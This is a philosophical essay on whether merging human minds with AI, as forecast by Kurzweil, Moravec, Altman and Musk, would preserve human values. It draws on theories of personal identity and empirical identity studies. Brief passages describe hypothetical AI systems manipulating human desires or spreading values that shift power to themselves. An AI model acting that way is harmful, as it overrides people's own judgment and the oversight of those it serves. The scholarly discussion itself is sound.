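# Personal identity and the preservation of human values in the case for merging with AI

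## The forecast that advanced AI will be us

Merger optimism is the view that joining human minds to machines removes, or greatly reduces, the problem of what goals advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will have. Some writers expect implants and other enhancements to turn living people into the superintelligent minds of the future. Others expect to copy human brains onto computers, or to build machines that succeed humanity as children succeed their parents. They all offer much the same reassurance, that people need not fear what the most capable minds will want because those minds will be human.

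The best-known forecaster of this kind is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed reading machines for the blind and has written about the future of computing since the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a related forecast in 1988. More recently, Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, have publicly argued for merging with AI. Their claims about what merging would achieve are not all the same.

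### The worry that merger answers

The worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell his argument that such a machine, having improved itself, would find further improvements, make those too, and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Whoever or whatever emerged from it would have enormous power over everyone else, so their goals would matter a great deal.

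Good's reasoning leaves that open. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A machine could be better than any person at science and planning and want only to compute more digits of pi. The thesis does not predict hostility, but it implies that surpassing people in intelligence would not by itself make a machine care about them. An indifferent machine could still use up the land and energy that people need.

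Most answers to the worry treat the AI as separate from people. Governments could regulate its development, engineers could confine it, or designers could try to give it goals that suit people. Merger optimists question this separation. They forecast that no separate AI will stay ahead of humanity for long, because people themselves will go through each successive increase in intelligence and become the superintelligence.

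### Kurzweil's sequence and its dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, described the basic mechanism. Robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, would travel through the capillaries into the brain without surgery and exchange signals with neurons there. They would sit in billions of places in the brain, rather than forming a single narrow link between it and a computer. An enhanced brain would have a million times as many connections as the roughly hundred trillion in a brain today. He predicted that machine intelligence would overtake the combined biological intelligence of humanity around 2030.

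Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave a fuller timetable. He predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine's intelligence to be indistinguishable from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. Nanobots would begin to expand human thinking around 2030, and the nonbiological part of that thinking would start to predominate by the end of the 2030s. He set 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his name for a period of technological change so rapid that it seems to break with all earlier history. He also expected uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, to become feasible in the late 2030s, but he thought most people would make the transition gradually instead.

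He expects minds to become mostly artificial because a biological brain has a more or less fixed capacity, while the machine part, he assumes, at least doubles in power every year. If the machine part begins at a thousandth of the brain's capacity, it equals the brain after ten yearly doublings. After twenty, it is about a thousand times larger, and the brain supplies roughly a tenth of one percent of the total. On this assumption, the part of the mind that started out with human goals is a tiny fraction of the whole within a couple of decades, and the question of values depends mainly on what the rest of the mind wants.

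Kurzweil has kept to this timeline. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he wrote that neural implants would improve memory and thinking during the 2020s, and that humans would merge with their technology before the end of the century. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still puts the transformation in 2045. Sam Kean's review of it in The American Scholar, *We Are the Borg*, quotes the prediction that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological". Human Life Review reprints a passage from the book's introduction that describes the last step as expanding the brain "with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", so that much of the added mind would run on remote computers. "In this way," Kurzweil continues, "we will merge with AI."

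David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Noema that it is premature to expect nanobots in the brain by the 2030s. The devices would need a power source, and they would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies and move through the tiny spaces between brain cells without damaging the proteins and sugars there.

A delay of that kind would weaken the claim that advanced AI will be us, as well as the timetable, because Kurzweil's dates already leave a gap between human-level AI and merging. In the 2008 article he expects the software of intelligence to be largely mastered by 2029, and he says that computers which reach the human level will "necessarily soar past it". He doesn't expect human thinking to become mostly nonbiological until the late 2030s. For about a decade, then, the most capable minds could be machines that nobody has merged with, and each year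 of delay in brain nanobots would lengthen that period. Kurzweil can reply that those machines also count as human, since people designed them and modelled them on the brain. But that is a different claim from saying that people become the machines, and it needs a separate defence.

Kean raises a further difficulty with an example from Kurzweil's book. In 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and viewers could see its runner-up guesses. One clue described a body with 736 members, elected every five years. Watson correctly answered the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage", which is not a body. Kurzweil himself concludes that the machine's cognition was "quite alien to our own". Kean asks whether connecting a brain to such different processes would produce anything but a jumble. Kurzweil proposes studying the brain and building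 artificial parts that work the same way, which may well solve the engineering problem. But if the added part is alien, the combined mind might not keep wanting what the brain wanted.

### "Because it will be us"

Kurzweil is less consistent about goals than about dates. His plainest statement on goals is in a short passage of the 2005 book on protection from unfriendly AI, where he writes that future AI will be embedded in human bodies and brains, and that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, singled out this sentence and complained that Kurzweil discusses the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology at length but gives so little space to those of AI.

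In this sentence, Kurzweil comes closer than any of the other forecasters to saying outright that merger makes AI safe, but he doesn't guarantee it. A few lines earlier he grants that there will be "no absolute protection against strong AI", and near the start of the book he says that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their "destructive inclinations". He also has a separate, more modest hope that AI will take on the values of the society that builds it. Still, by using the word "because", he makes the AI's identity with humanity the reason for expecting shared values.

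Kurzweil uses "us" very broadly. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will continue a civilization that already consists of humans and machines, and because even the nonbiological forms will derive from biological design. Asked what will remain unmistakably human in such a world, he names only our species' drive to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its current limits. A machine could meet that standard without caring about people, for example by spreading across the galaxy and turning planets into computers.

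He also expects some human motivations to change. He notes that certain emotional responses are tuned to frail biological bodies, and that future machine intelligence will have responses redesigned for its sturdier bodies. The change may be harmless in cases like fear of heights, which a mind with a backup would have little need for. But fear, attachment and sympathy affect what people care about, and he does not say which of them the redesign would leave unchanged.

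Kurzweil concedes that enhancement does not necessarily relieve the alarm of people who decline to merge, since they want to stay as they are and keep their place at the top. In the 2001 essay he wrote that machines would look to them like "transcendent servants", meeting all their needs with a very small fraction of the machines' mental output. He repeats the promise in the 2005 book, and in one of its invented dialogues he says he expects the new intelligence to have great respect for its biological heritage. His character Molly, a woman of 2004, is not reassured. When he compares the care she can expect to people's efforts to preserve the rain forest, she remarks sarcastically on how well that is going. To his credit, he included the objection, but the dialogue moves on without an answer to it.

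### Moravec, Altman and Musk

Moravec bases the forecast on descent. His book *Robot* (1999), as Kurzweil quotes it, presents the machines of the 2040s as humanity's evolutionary heirs, which will acquire human skills and "share our goals and values". He also wanted living people to join the machines themselves, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he had looked for ways to do this, including an imagined operation that moves a mind from the brain into a computer. His explicit statement about human values concerns the heirs rather than the people who would join them.

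In *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay, Altman argues that superhuman AI is going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concludes that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he describes, humanity serves as the start-up program for digital intelligence and then fades into a side branch of evolution.

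The two species in Altman's scenario fight because they want the same thing, so he relies on mutual concern rather than shared goals to keep the peace. Everyone, he writes, should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". This is a hope about how the merged minds will feel towards one another. He gives no reason to think that merging would produce this concern, and the history of human warfare suggests that belonging to the same species is not enough.

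The essay also defines a merge loosely. Altman writes that it might mean electrodes in the brain or people becoming really close friends with a chatbot. In the second case there are still two minds, each with its own goals, and nothing about the human determines the chatbot's. Altman believes the merge has already begun. In his account of its first years, phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and he himself became extremely addicted to the internet and is angry more often than he used to be. Perhaps his deeper goals survived, since he tried to resist, but his experience is evidence against the idea that a merge leaves human wants unchanged.

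Since then Altman has kept using the word "merge" but has said little more about values. In his 2025 essay, reported in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he writes that the singularity comes bit by bit and that "the merge happens slowly". On May 1, 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this post with the 2017 essay and read it as an attempt to calm people whose jobs AI threatens. The two statements can be reconciled, since a merged human is in a sense an augmented one, but neither includes a claim about what the resulting minds will want.

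At Neuralink's public presentation in San Francisco in July 2019, Musk said that even benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link between brain and computer would give them the option of going along with it. Kurzweil sometimes argues the same way. In a 2012 interview, Qualcomm's *The Man-Machine Merger*, he says that by 2045 people will be unable to follow the pace of change unless they enhance their own intelligence with AI. This is possibly a good reason to merge, and merging could help people defend their interests against machines that do not share them. But it gives no assurance about the goals of people who have merged, who could keep up with the machines in every respect and still end up wanting things that would have appalled them at the start.

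### The argument in four lines

None of these authors sets the reasoning out in full. Put together from what they do say, the merger argument runs as follows:

1. Humans will become, by gradual steps, the most capable minds or part of them.
2. Each step leaves the same person or a descendant of humans.
3. Whatever is the same person as a human, or descends from humans, has human values.
4. So the most capable minds will have human values.

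"Values" here covers a mind's final goals and also the standards by which it revises them.

Kurzweil comes closest to the first premise, with a series of dated steps from implants to a mostly artificial mind. Altman also describes a gradual process, but without the engineering detail. Musk treats the premise as a goal, because he expects that people without implants won't be able to keep up with AI.

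The second premise combines two claims, that advanced AI will be the same as us and that it will be descended from us. Kurzweil relies on sameness. At the end of the *Scientific American* article, he asks what the difference is between a human brain enhanced a millionfold by implants and an artificial intelligence that engineers copied from the brain and then enhanced, and he plainly doubts that there is much of one. In the same article, he admits that scanning raises a puzzle, because the copy would insist that it was Ray Kurzweil while the old Ray was still there in his carbon-based brain. Moravec relies on descent, as does Altman when he calls humanity the first species ever to design its own descendants.

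There is less to cite for the third premise. Moravec predicts that the heirs will share human goals and values, but his prediction is about particular machines and is not a general rule about descendants. Kurzweil's "because it will be us" comes closer, since it works as a reason only if being us is enough to have our values, but he never states or argues for that rule. Altman leaves the step out, and Musk's argument does not need it. The conclusion is also Kurzweil's more than anyone else's.

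Even if the conclusion is true, it is less reassuring than it seems. Hibbard quotes Kurzweil's sentence and asks "But which of us?" He answers that it will be the wealthy and powerful first, and everyone else later if those people allow it. He expects unregulated enhancement to open gaps in intelligence wider than the one between people and their pets, among beings who have kept all their competitive instincts. He points out that nuclear weapons are also under the control of "us", and nobody takes that as an argument against regulating them. The problem in the future he describes is that human values have survived, including the unpleasant ones. His objection is therefore to the assumption that a world run by minds with human values is safe for most humans, not to the argument's logic.

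The argument is most vulnerable in its logic. The first premise is a forecast that later events will confirm or refute. The second can be made true just by using "human" or "descendant" as broadly as Kurzweil does. Even if both are true, they don't imply anything about what the most capable minds will want. Only the third premise connects being human, or coming from humans, with having human goals, and it is the one the forecasters support least. Because the conclusion depends on this premise, the following sections test it, beginning with what it takes to be the same person.

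## What makes someone the same person over time

The phrase "the same person" has two everyday uses. A woman who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "that's me" means that she and the child are one individual, however little they now have in common. Philosophers call this numerical identity. The other use concerns similarity of character. A man who says his brother "isn't the same person" since the divorce means that his brother has changed, though he is still the same individual.

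*Personal Identity*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, describes an imaginary woman called Baffles who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Asking whether Baffles has become a different person already assumes that she still exists, because only someone who exists both before and after can have changed. People can also be alike without being numerically identical. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities, and so presumably all his values, but they are two people, and the twin's survival would not keep Chalmers alive.

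The second premise of the merger argument is partly about numerical identity, while the third is about similarity in values. Baffles could remain the same individual while wanting entirely new things, and the twin wants what Chalmers wants without being him. The third premise could still be true of persons if the right account of identity made keeping one's values a condition of survival, but most accounts that philosophers have proposed don't include that condition.

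### Bodies, minds and patterns

On brute-physical views, a person continues to exist as long as the right physical thing does, usually the living human organism, regardless of her values. The person still exists even if the organism is in an irreversible vegetative state with no mental life. Someone with Kurzweil's nanobots in her brain would remain the same person while the organism lived, however much the nanobots changed her wishes. An upload probably would not be her, since no organism moves into the computer. Chalmers expects biological theorists to deny that a person can survive by uploading.

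These views have a consequence that most people find hard to accept. Suppose surgeons move Anna's brain into Beth's empty skull. The patient who wakes up has Anna's memories and is sure that she is Anna, but a brute-physical theorist has to say that she is Beth with a new brain, and that Anna is the body left without one. Some philosophers avoid this by identifying the person with the brain. On their view the patient is Anna, as most people would expect, but values are no safer, because injury or disease can change what a person values even though the brain is still the same one.

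Most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have supported psychological-continuity views. On these views, a future being is you if it inherits, in the right way, your mental features, such as your beliefs, memories, preferences and capacity for rational thought. Values count because preferences are among these features, but the standard versions do not require values in particular to last. For example, a man can drop his politics and keep his memories, his skills and most of his beliefs.

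Under the causal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a later being is psychologically connected with you now if she has her mental states in large part because of yours. This explains how people survive dreamless sleep, which leaves them no experiences to remember. The sleeper's beliefs persist and cause the beliefs she wakes up with. The definition also means that a change of values can be a connection. For example, a believer who loses her faith after years of thinking about it has her new outlook partly because of the old one.

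Moravec and Kurzweil favour a related account, the pattern view. They argue that a person is a pattern of information and activity, and that the material carrying the pattern doesn't matter. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called this "pattern identity" and contrasted it with "body identity". Kurzweil supports the view by pointing out that the body keeps replacing its matter while the pattern persists.

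The pattern view supports merger optimism in one respect, because a copy that accurately reproduces the whole pattern starts out with the original's values. It is much less clear that the copy is the same person as the original. Kurzweil's own puzzle shows why, since in it the copy wakes up while the old Ray is still there. Philosophers discuss a similar case called brain-state transfer, in which a machine copies everything in one brain to another and erases what each held before. Sydney Shoemaker thinks the person goes with the contents, and Peter Unger disagrees.

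The pattern view also does not require a person's values to stay the same after copying. If the pattern had to remain exactly the same, learning even a telephone number would end the person's existence. Defenders of the view therefore have to allow the pattern to change gradually, and those changes can include changes in values. Enhancement, unlike copying, is meant to change the pattern.

Dividing a brain, like copying a mind, could produce two candidates for being the same person. Surgeons sometimes remove a whole cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose they moved each hemisphere into a separate body. The two resulting patients, whom the encyclopedia entry calls Lefty and Righty, would both be psychologically continuous with the original person, but one person cannot be identical with two. The most common solution is a rule against branching, under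 which a person survives only if exactly one later person is continuous with them. The original person would then cease to exist, although Lefty and Righty may both have inherited all of that person's values.

Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of the modern debate, concluded from such cases that people should care whether someone in the future will have the right psychological relations to them, not whether that someone is the same person. Merger optimists could use this view to argue that if uploading kills a person but passes on her values, human values might survive even if no humans do. But that argument doesn't depend on the upload being the same person, so optimists would have to show directly that the values pass on.

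A few philosophers reject the choice between body and mind. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) describes minimalist accounts, which place identity in the continuation of bare sentience. On these accounts, a mind could lose all its goals and still be the same person, as long as it continued to feel something. The paper also describes narrative accounts, which tie identity to the story of a person's life. Values can matter more on these accounts, though life stories often include changes in values, such as a conversion or a loss of faith. Trenton Merricks denies that there is any informative rule for survival and treats mental and physical continuity only as evidence of survival.

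### Connectedness and continuity

The simplest psychological view holds that you are whichever past person's experiences you can remember. An objection to this view dates from the eighteenth century. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory rule, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

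The standard repair is to distinguish psychological connectedness from psychological continuity, a difference Parfit emphasized. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience or a trait, belief or intention that has persisted. It comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections. The old woman has hardly any direct links to the student, but the two are continuous because strong links join each stage of the life to the next.

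Wiley and Koene (2016) write in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that a man has less in common with his ten-year-old self at thirty than he did at twenty. By eighty, nothing of the child may be left, though nobody would say that he died along the way. Suppose, as an illustration, that a person has 100 traits, counting memories, tastes, beliefs and values, and that 40 of them are replaced at random each decade.

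| Age | Traits shared with ten years before | Traits left from age 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 36 |
| 40 | 60 | 22 |
| 50 | 60 | 13 |
| 60 | 60 | 8 |
| 70 | 60 | 5 |
| 80 | 60 | 3 |

Suppose a person keeps 60 of every 100 traits from one decade to the next, and that this counts as a strong connection. A man of eighty is then fully continuous with the boy he was at ten, because each decade between them is strongly connected to the next, even though he keeps only about three of every 100 traits the boy had.

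Real traits are not equally likely to disappear, and values may well be more durable than tastes. If each value has a 95 percent chance of lasting any given decade, about 70 percent of them will last all seven decades. A continuous life may keep its values or lose them, because continuity depends on how many links connect neighbouring stages and doesn't determine which links last.

It also sets no limit on how fast a mind can change. A mind that kept 99 percent of its traits from each day to the next would hardly notice the change overnight, but under the same assumption of random loss, it would have less than 3 percent of its original traits after a year. This matters for the merger argument because gradual steps are part of its first premise. Small steps are good evidence of continuity, but not that the end of the process will resemble the beginning, especially for minds that change as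 fast as Kurzweil expects.

### The Russian who expects to lose his ideals

Parfit also gave an example in which the broken connection is a value. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later wants her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the husband she then has only as "his corrupted later self".

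In middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might plausibly regard herself as still bound by her promise. She made it to the young man, and she may feel that the older one cannot release her from it. It may seem to her that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now wants would betray the man she loved and married.

The Russian's wife would be going too far if she concluded that her husband was dead. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, points out that Parfit does not claim that the two Russians are numerically distinct, and that people confidently go on calling her the older man's wife. It isn't obvious how she could treat him as somebody else when he asks about the land and as the same man when he comes home for dinner. *Reasons and Persons* presents the case as a favourable illustration of Parfit's theory,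 but *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), in *Analysis*, replies that things are more complex than he envisages and that his world might be far harder to live in.

The young man's own reasoning bears more directly on merging. He expects to be alive at fifty in the ordinary sense, with the same body and many of the same memories, but he thinks he may want something else by then. He worries about the peasants precisely because he will be the landowner, so the person best placed to undo his plan will have his name, his signature and his legal rights. He therefore relies on a document, and on someone whose loyalty to his present ideals he trusts more than his own.

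### What people mean by "still him"

Outside philosophy, people often talk as the young Russian does. The usual example is Phineas Gage, an American railroad worker. In 1848 an accident drove an iron rod through the front of his brain, and people who had known him as mild-mannered and responsible reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". The story is disputed. The Psychologist reports that, according to a reappraisal due largely to the historian Malcolm Macmillan, Gage made an impressive social recovery.

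*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies, with American participants, of which mental traits people consider most important to being the same person. In one study, 148 people read about Jim, who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read one of five outcomes and rated the statement that the patient is still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost all his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience, the only outcome for which the average passed the neutral midpoint of 4 into disagreement.

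The average participant still leaned slightly towards calling the patient Jim when he no longer wanted anything, and so had no final goals left. In another of the studies, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated the effect from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (completely different). Moral traits averaged 60.7 and personality traits 51.8, while desires and preferences averaged 40.4, about the same as memories at 39.2. Losing the wish to be a doctor scored 35.5, compared with 64.3 for losing empathy for the suffering of others.

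The other three studies used different scenarios. In one, 318 people judged which traits a soul would take into a new body. In another, 118 people chose which traits would survive reincarnation, and they picked honesty in 89 percent of the trials that included it and intelligence in 38 percent. In the third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years apart. Moral traits ranked first in all three. People therefore seem to include values in their idea of who someone is, but mainly moral ones. A mind merged with AI could count as the same person by this standard if it kept its honesty and kindness, even after most of its other goals had changed.

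Imaginary brain transplants may be a poor guide to how people judge real changes, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed relatives and friends of patients with brain disease. They recruited 248 volunteers through online support groups, three quarters of whom described a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can damage empathy and social restraint. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mostly affects movement. The volunteers reported how the patient's traits had changed and answered four questions about identity.

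Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three illnesses interfered with daily life about equally, so general severity is unlikely to explain the differences. In a statistical model that included several symptoms, moral change was by far the best predictor of how much the patient seemed to have lost their identity (standardised coefficient 0.73). Difficulty with language had a weaker effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

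These are real families, and most of the volunteers saw the patient every day. But each volunteer rated both the moral change and the loss of identity. A wife who feels she lives with a stranger may judge her husband's character more harshly for that reason, so the coefficient doesn't show which judgment comes first.

Both projects may also have measured something other than numerical identity, which many philosophers take to be all or nothing. A scale from 0 to 100 is better suited to similarity of character. Strohminger and Nichols acknowledge this in the 2014 paper, and reply that ordinary people do seem to think a self can survive in part. However, their question about the ageing friend asked how much each change would alter his "true self", the part of a person that seems most authentic, and a person can lose touch with that part and still exist. Strohminger (2017), written with two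 colleagues, lists the "essential self" of the 2014 studies among psychologists' many names for the true self.

Tobia worded his question more carefully. He asked people which of two imaginary observers they agreed with, one who thinks that a single person has changed or one who thinks that the original person no longer exists. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly agree it was the same person) to 7 (strongly agree it was a different person). Among 140 people who read a version of the Gage story, the average was 3.26 for those who read that he went from kind to cruel and 2.61 for those who read that he went from cruel to kind. Another 140 read about the Russian. The average was 3.63 when he lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he began as an anti-socialist and later wanted the peasants to have the land.

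Tobia's main finding is that decline seems to threaten identity more than an equally large improvement does. The effects are modest, and in the Russian experiment the observers also disagreed about whether the wife was free of her promise, so some participants may have been answering that question instead of the one about identity. All four averages were below the midpoint of 4, which matters as much for the merger argument. On average, participants leaned towards seeing a changed person rather than a new one, even when kindness had turned into cruelty.

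The effect of direction is a reason to be wary of the reassurance that enhanced people will "still be us". Tobia's example is Charlie Gordon in the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes far more intelligent after an operation. One commentator describes the brilliant Charlie as the real one, previously hidden by his disability. But Tobia notes that the operation also makes him crueller and more selfish. Readers who admire his gain in intelligence may see the same man and not look closely at what else has changed.

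Later work partly supports and partly complicates the 2014 result. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a project summary that covers a 2016 paper by Prinz and Nichols, reports that moral change, for better or worse, disrupts identity more than memory loss does, and that the preference for moral traits shrinks or disappears in people who score high on a measure of psychopathy. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) say that ordinary ideas of identity emphasise morality as well as memory. In The Brains Blog's symposium on a later paper by Tobia, Jennifer Rowe asked whether people would more readily accept the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced the change. If so, an enhanced mind that was pleased with its new goals would also more easily persuade others that it was still itself.

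Philosophers and ordinary speakers tend to answer different questions. On most philosophical accounts, a person can survive a complete change of values. In everyday speech, "he's still himself" often implies that his moral character is intact. The phrase "it will be us" can carry the same implication even if no one has shown it to be true.

### Schneider's objection to the second premise

The American philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the second premise is easy to satisfy, even for people who add to their brains slowly. In *The Future of the Mind*, she describes someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, years later gets another to connect her to the internet, and then keeps adding more. "At what point will you even be you?" Schneider asks. If the changes are drastic enough, someone else may end up living the better life this person wanted for herself.

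The opinion essay *Should You Merge With A.I.?* argues that knowingly giving up an essential property, one without which you would not exist, would be "tantamount to suicide", however intelligent the resulting mind. It also grants that there is no clear answer about which properties are essential. In Nautilus, Schneider complains that she doesn't know whether people who publicise the merger, including Musk, have considered the classic positions on personal identity. *Could You Merge with AI?* (Schneider and Turner, 2020) adds that radical enhancements might not bring longevity or human flourishing even if they were medically safe.

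A defender of psychological continuity could reply that if each chip changes only a little, every stage has strong connections with the next, and no single operation ends the person. Parfit would probably add that Schneider's question about the exact point need not have an answer. According to Wiley and Koene, he considered imaginary series in which one person turns into another by small steps, and held that in the middle cases it may be empty to ask whether the original person is still there.

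That reply works better for some enhancements than for others, since the causal condition requires later mental states to exist in large part because of earlier ones. A chip that helps a woman remember what she has learned and pursue what she already wants adds to her connections with her past, but a chip with preferences set by its manufacturer does not. If parts of the second kind eventually do most of her thinking, as Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part to do, it becomes hard to say that her mental states are largely the result of her earlier ones, even if she installed the parts one at a time over forty years. In that case, adding the parts slowly would not be enough to make the second premise true, and its defenders would also need to know where the parts got their goals.

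## What it means to keep the same values

Value preservation means that a later mind has the same final goals as an earlier one, or goals that the earlier mind would endorse on reflection. The definition includes the second option because people sometimes change their goals for good reasons, such as learning something about how to live, and a stricter definition would count those changes as losses. But this option also makes the definition harder to apply, because what a mind would endorse on reflection is rarely obvious, even to that mind.

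People can change how they pursue their values without changing the values themselves. A doctor who closes her practice to campaign for clean water may still want fewer children to die, as she always has. Her colleague may keep the same job for forty years and gradually stop caring about his patients. An observer who looked only at their careers would probably misjudge whose values had changed.

### What would have to carry over

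Suppose that Ines, a schoolteacher, cares about her children's happiness, honesty and music, and that she enhances her mind over thirty years. Her values would change most obviously if she lost one of these goals, but they would also change if she kept all three and weighed them differently. Today she would tell her son an unwelcome truth even if it spoiled his week. If she later considered honesty only when her other values were evenly balanced, she would still care about the same three things but would treat her son quite differently.

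The concepts in her goals also have to keep their meaning in new situations. "My children's happiness" is clear in ordinary family life, but much less clear once a device can keep her son content all day whatever happens to him, or once he can run as ten copies. The later Ines might sincerely report the same goal but apply it to things that would horrify the present one. Tests on familiar cases would not reveal the difference, because two concepts can give the same result in every case anyone has met and still differ on the next one. An enhanced mind would presumably meet new cases all the time.

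Finally, Ines has standards for revising her goals. She might reconsider honesty after hearing a good argument, or after seeing what a lie did to a friend, but she would not accept a blow to the head as a reason to change. If these standards change, her other values could change for reasons she would now reject, and the later Ines may be satisfied with the results because she will judge them by the new standards.

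Checking all this by introspection would be difficult. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that people's final goals are extremely complicated and that introspection doesn't reveal how complicated they are. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, cites psychological research which found that people are often unaware of their own values. So if Ines wrote down what she cares about before her first implant and checked the list every year, she could still lose a value she had never thought to write down.

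### Growth, drift and corruption

A change of goals is growth if the earlier self would endorse it on reflection. Value drift is a change that the earlier self did not choose and would not endorse. The word "drift" suits changes that build up through ordinary living without anyone intending them, while "corruption" is a better word when disease, a drug or another agent changes someone's goals by bypassing her judgement.

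Yudkowsky and colleagues want to allow values to grow, because an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they expect most random changes to values to be worse than no change. They propose testing changes by asking what people would say if they knew more, thought faster, considered more moral arguments and could reflect on and modify themselves. They link this test to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state in which a person has adjusted her principles and particular judgements until they agree.

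Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and that paper's first author, had made a related point in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Calling a change an improvement requires a criterion, and he argues that for human morality, that criterion physically exists only in human brains. If a merged mind lost it, the mind might go on changing, but nothing would steer the changes towards what people would recognise as better.

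The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music, which mostly bores her now. She acts on a partial grasp of the music's value and expects to understand it better as she goes. When she enrols, she endorses the project but doesn't have the taste to judge the result. Whether her earlier self would approve of what she later comes to love is therefore at best a partial test of growth.

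In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that people can choose to become vampires. Friends who have done it all say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand what it is like. Her real-life example is having a first child, which can teach parents something they could not have learned any other way and can also change what they want. In such cases a person cannot work out beforehand how much she will value the outcome, and her approval afterwards may result from the change itself. By the same reasoning, enthusiastic reports from people who have merged with AI would be weak evidence that merging preserves values.

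Callard's student is in a better position than Paul's vampire because she can stop after a few weeks if she finds the music empty. Enhancement in stages, with pauses for judgement, would therefore more plausibly count as growth than one large operation. But someone who cares only about the outcome will object that an implant producing the same love of music overnight should count equally. The disagreement is over whether growth requires a person to reach her new values through her own reasons, or only that she would have approved of them.

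A well-known case of drift comes from Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont, where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied the students in the 1930s. Most came from prosperous, conservative families, and many became markedly more liberal while they were there. The women could fairly call this growth, since they had learned about the Depression from teachers who took it seriously. Their parents might have called it corruption, and Newcomb did find that liberal views carried prestige on campus, which suggests that some students simply absorbed the opinions of the people they admired.

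Asking what each woman would have endorsed at eighteen, after reflection, would not settle the matter, because her answer might have depended on whether she heard her professors' arguments or her father's first. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues more generally that even one person might reach different values depending on somewhat arbitrary features of how she reflected. If so, a person's reflective values are better thought of as a range than as a single set, and drift means ending up outside that range. Parfit's young Russian set a very narrow range when he treated any loss of his socialist ideals as corruption, even though he might later give some of them up because he had learned something about farming.

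In the clear cases of corruption, later approval is worthless as evidence. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a machine that is programmed to satisfy people's preferences and does so by altering their brains, giving them desires that are very easy to satisfy. Everybody would then be content. They also warn that AGIs with a deep understanding of psychology could spread values that shifted power to themselves. People have some resistance to this kind of influence. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that cult brainwashing is generally ineffective and that most members eventually leave. That resistance exists because persuasion has to work through a mind's existing dispositions, but a device that acts directly on the brain could bypass them.

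In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch case that is harder to classify. Doctors had treated a 62-year-old man for severe Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses to structures deep in the brain. The stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic, and he spent recklessly and ran up debts. When it was off, his judgement returned but he was bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than leave it off and live in a nursing home.

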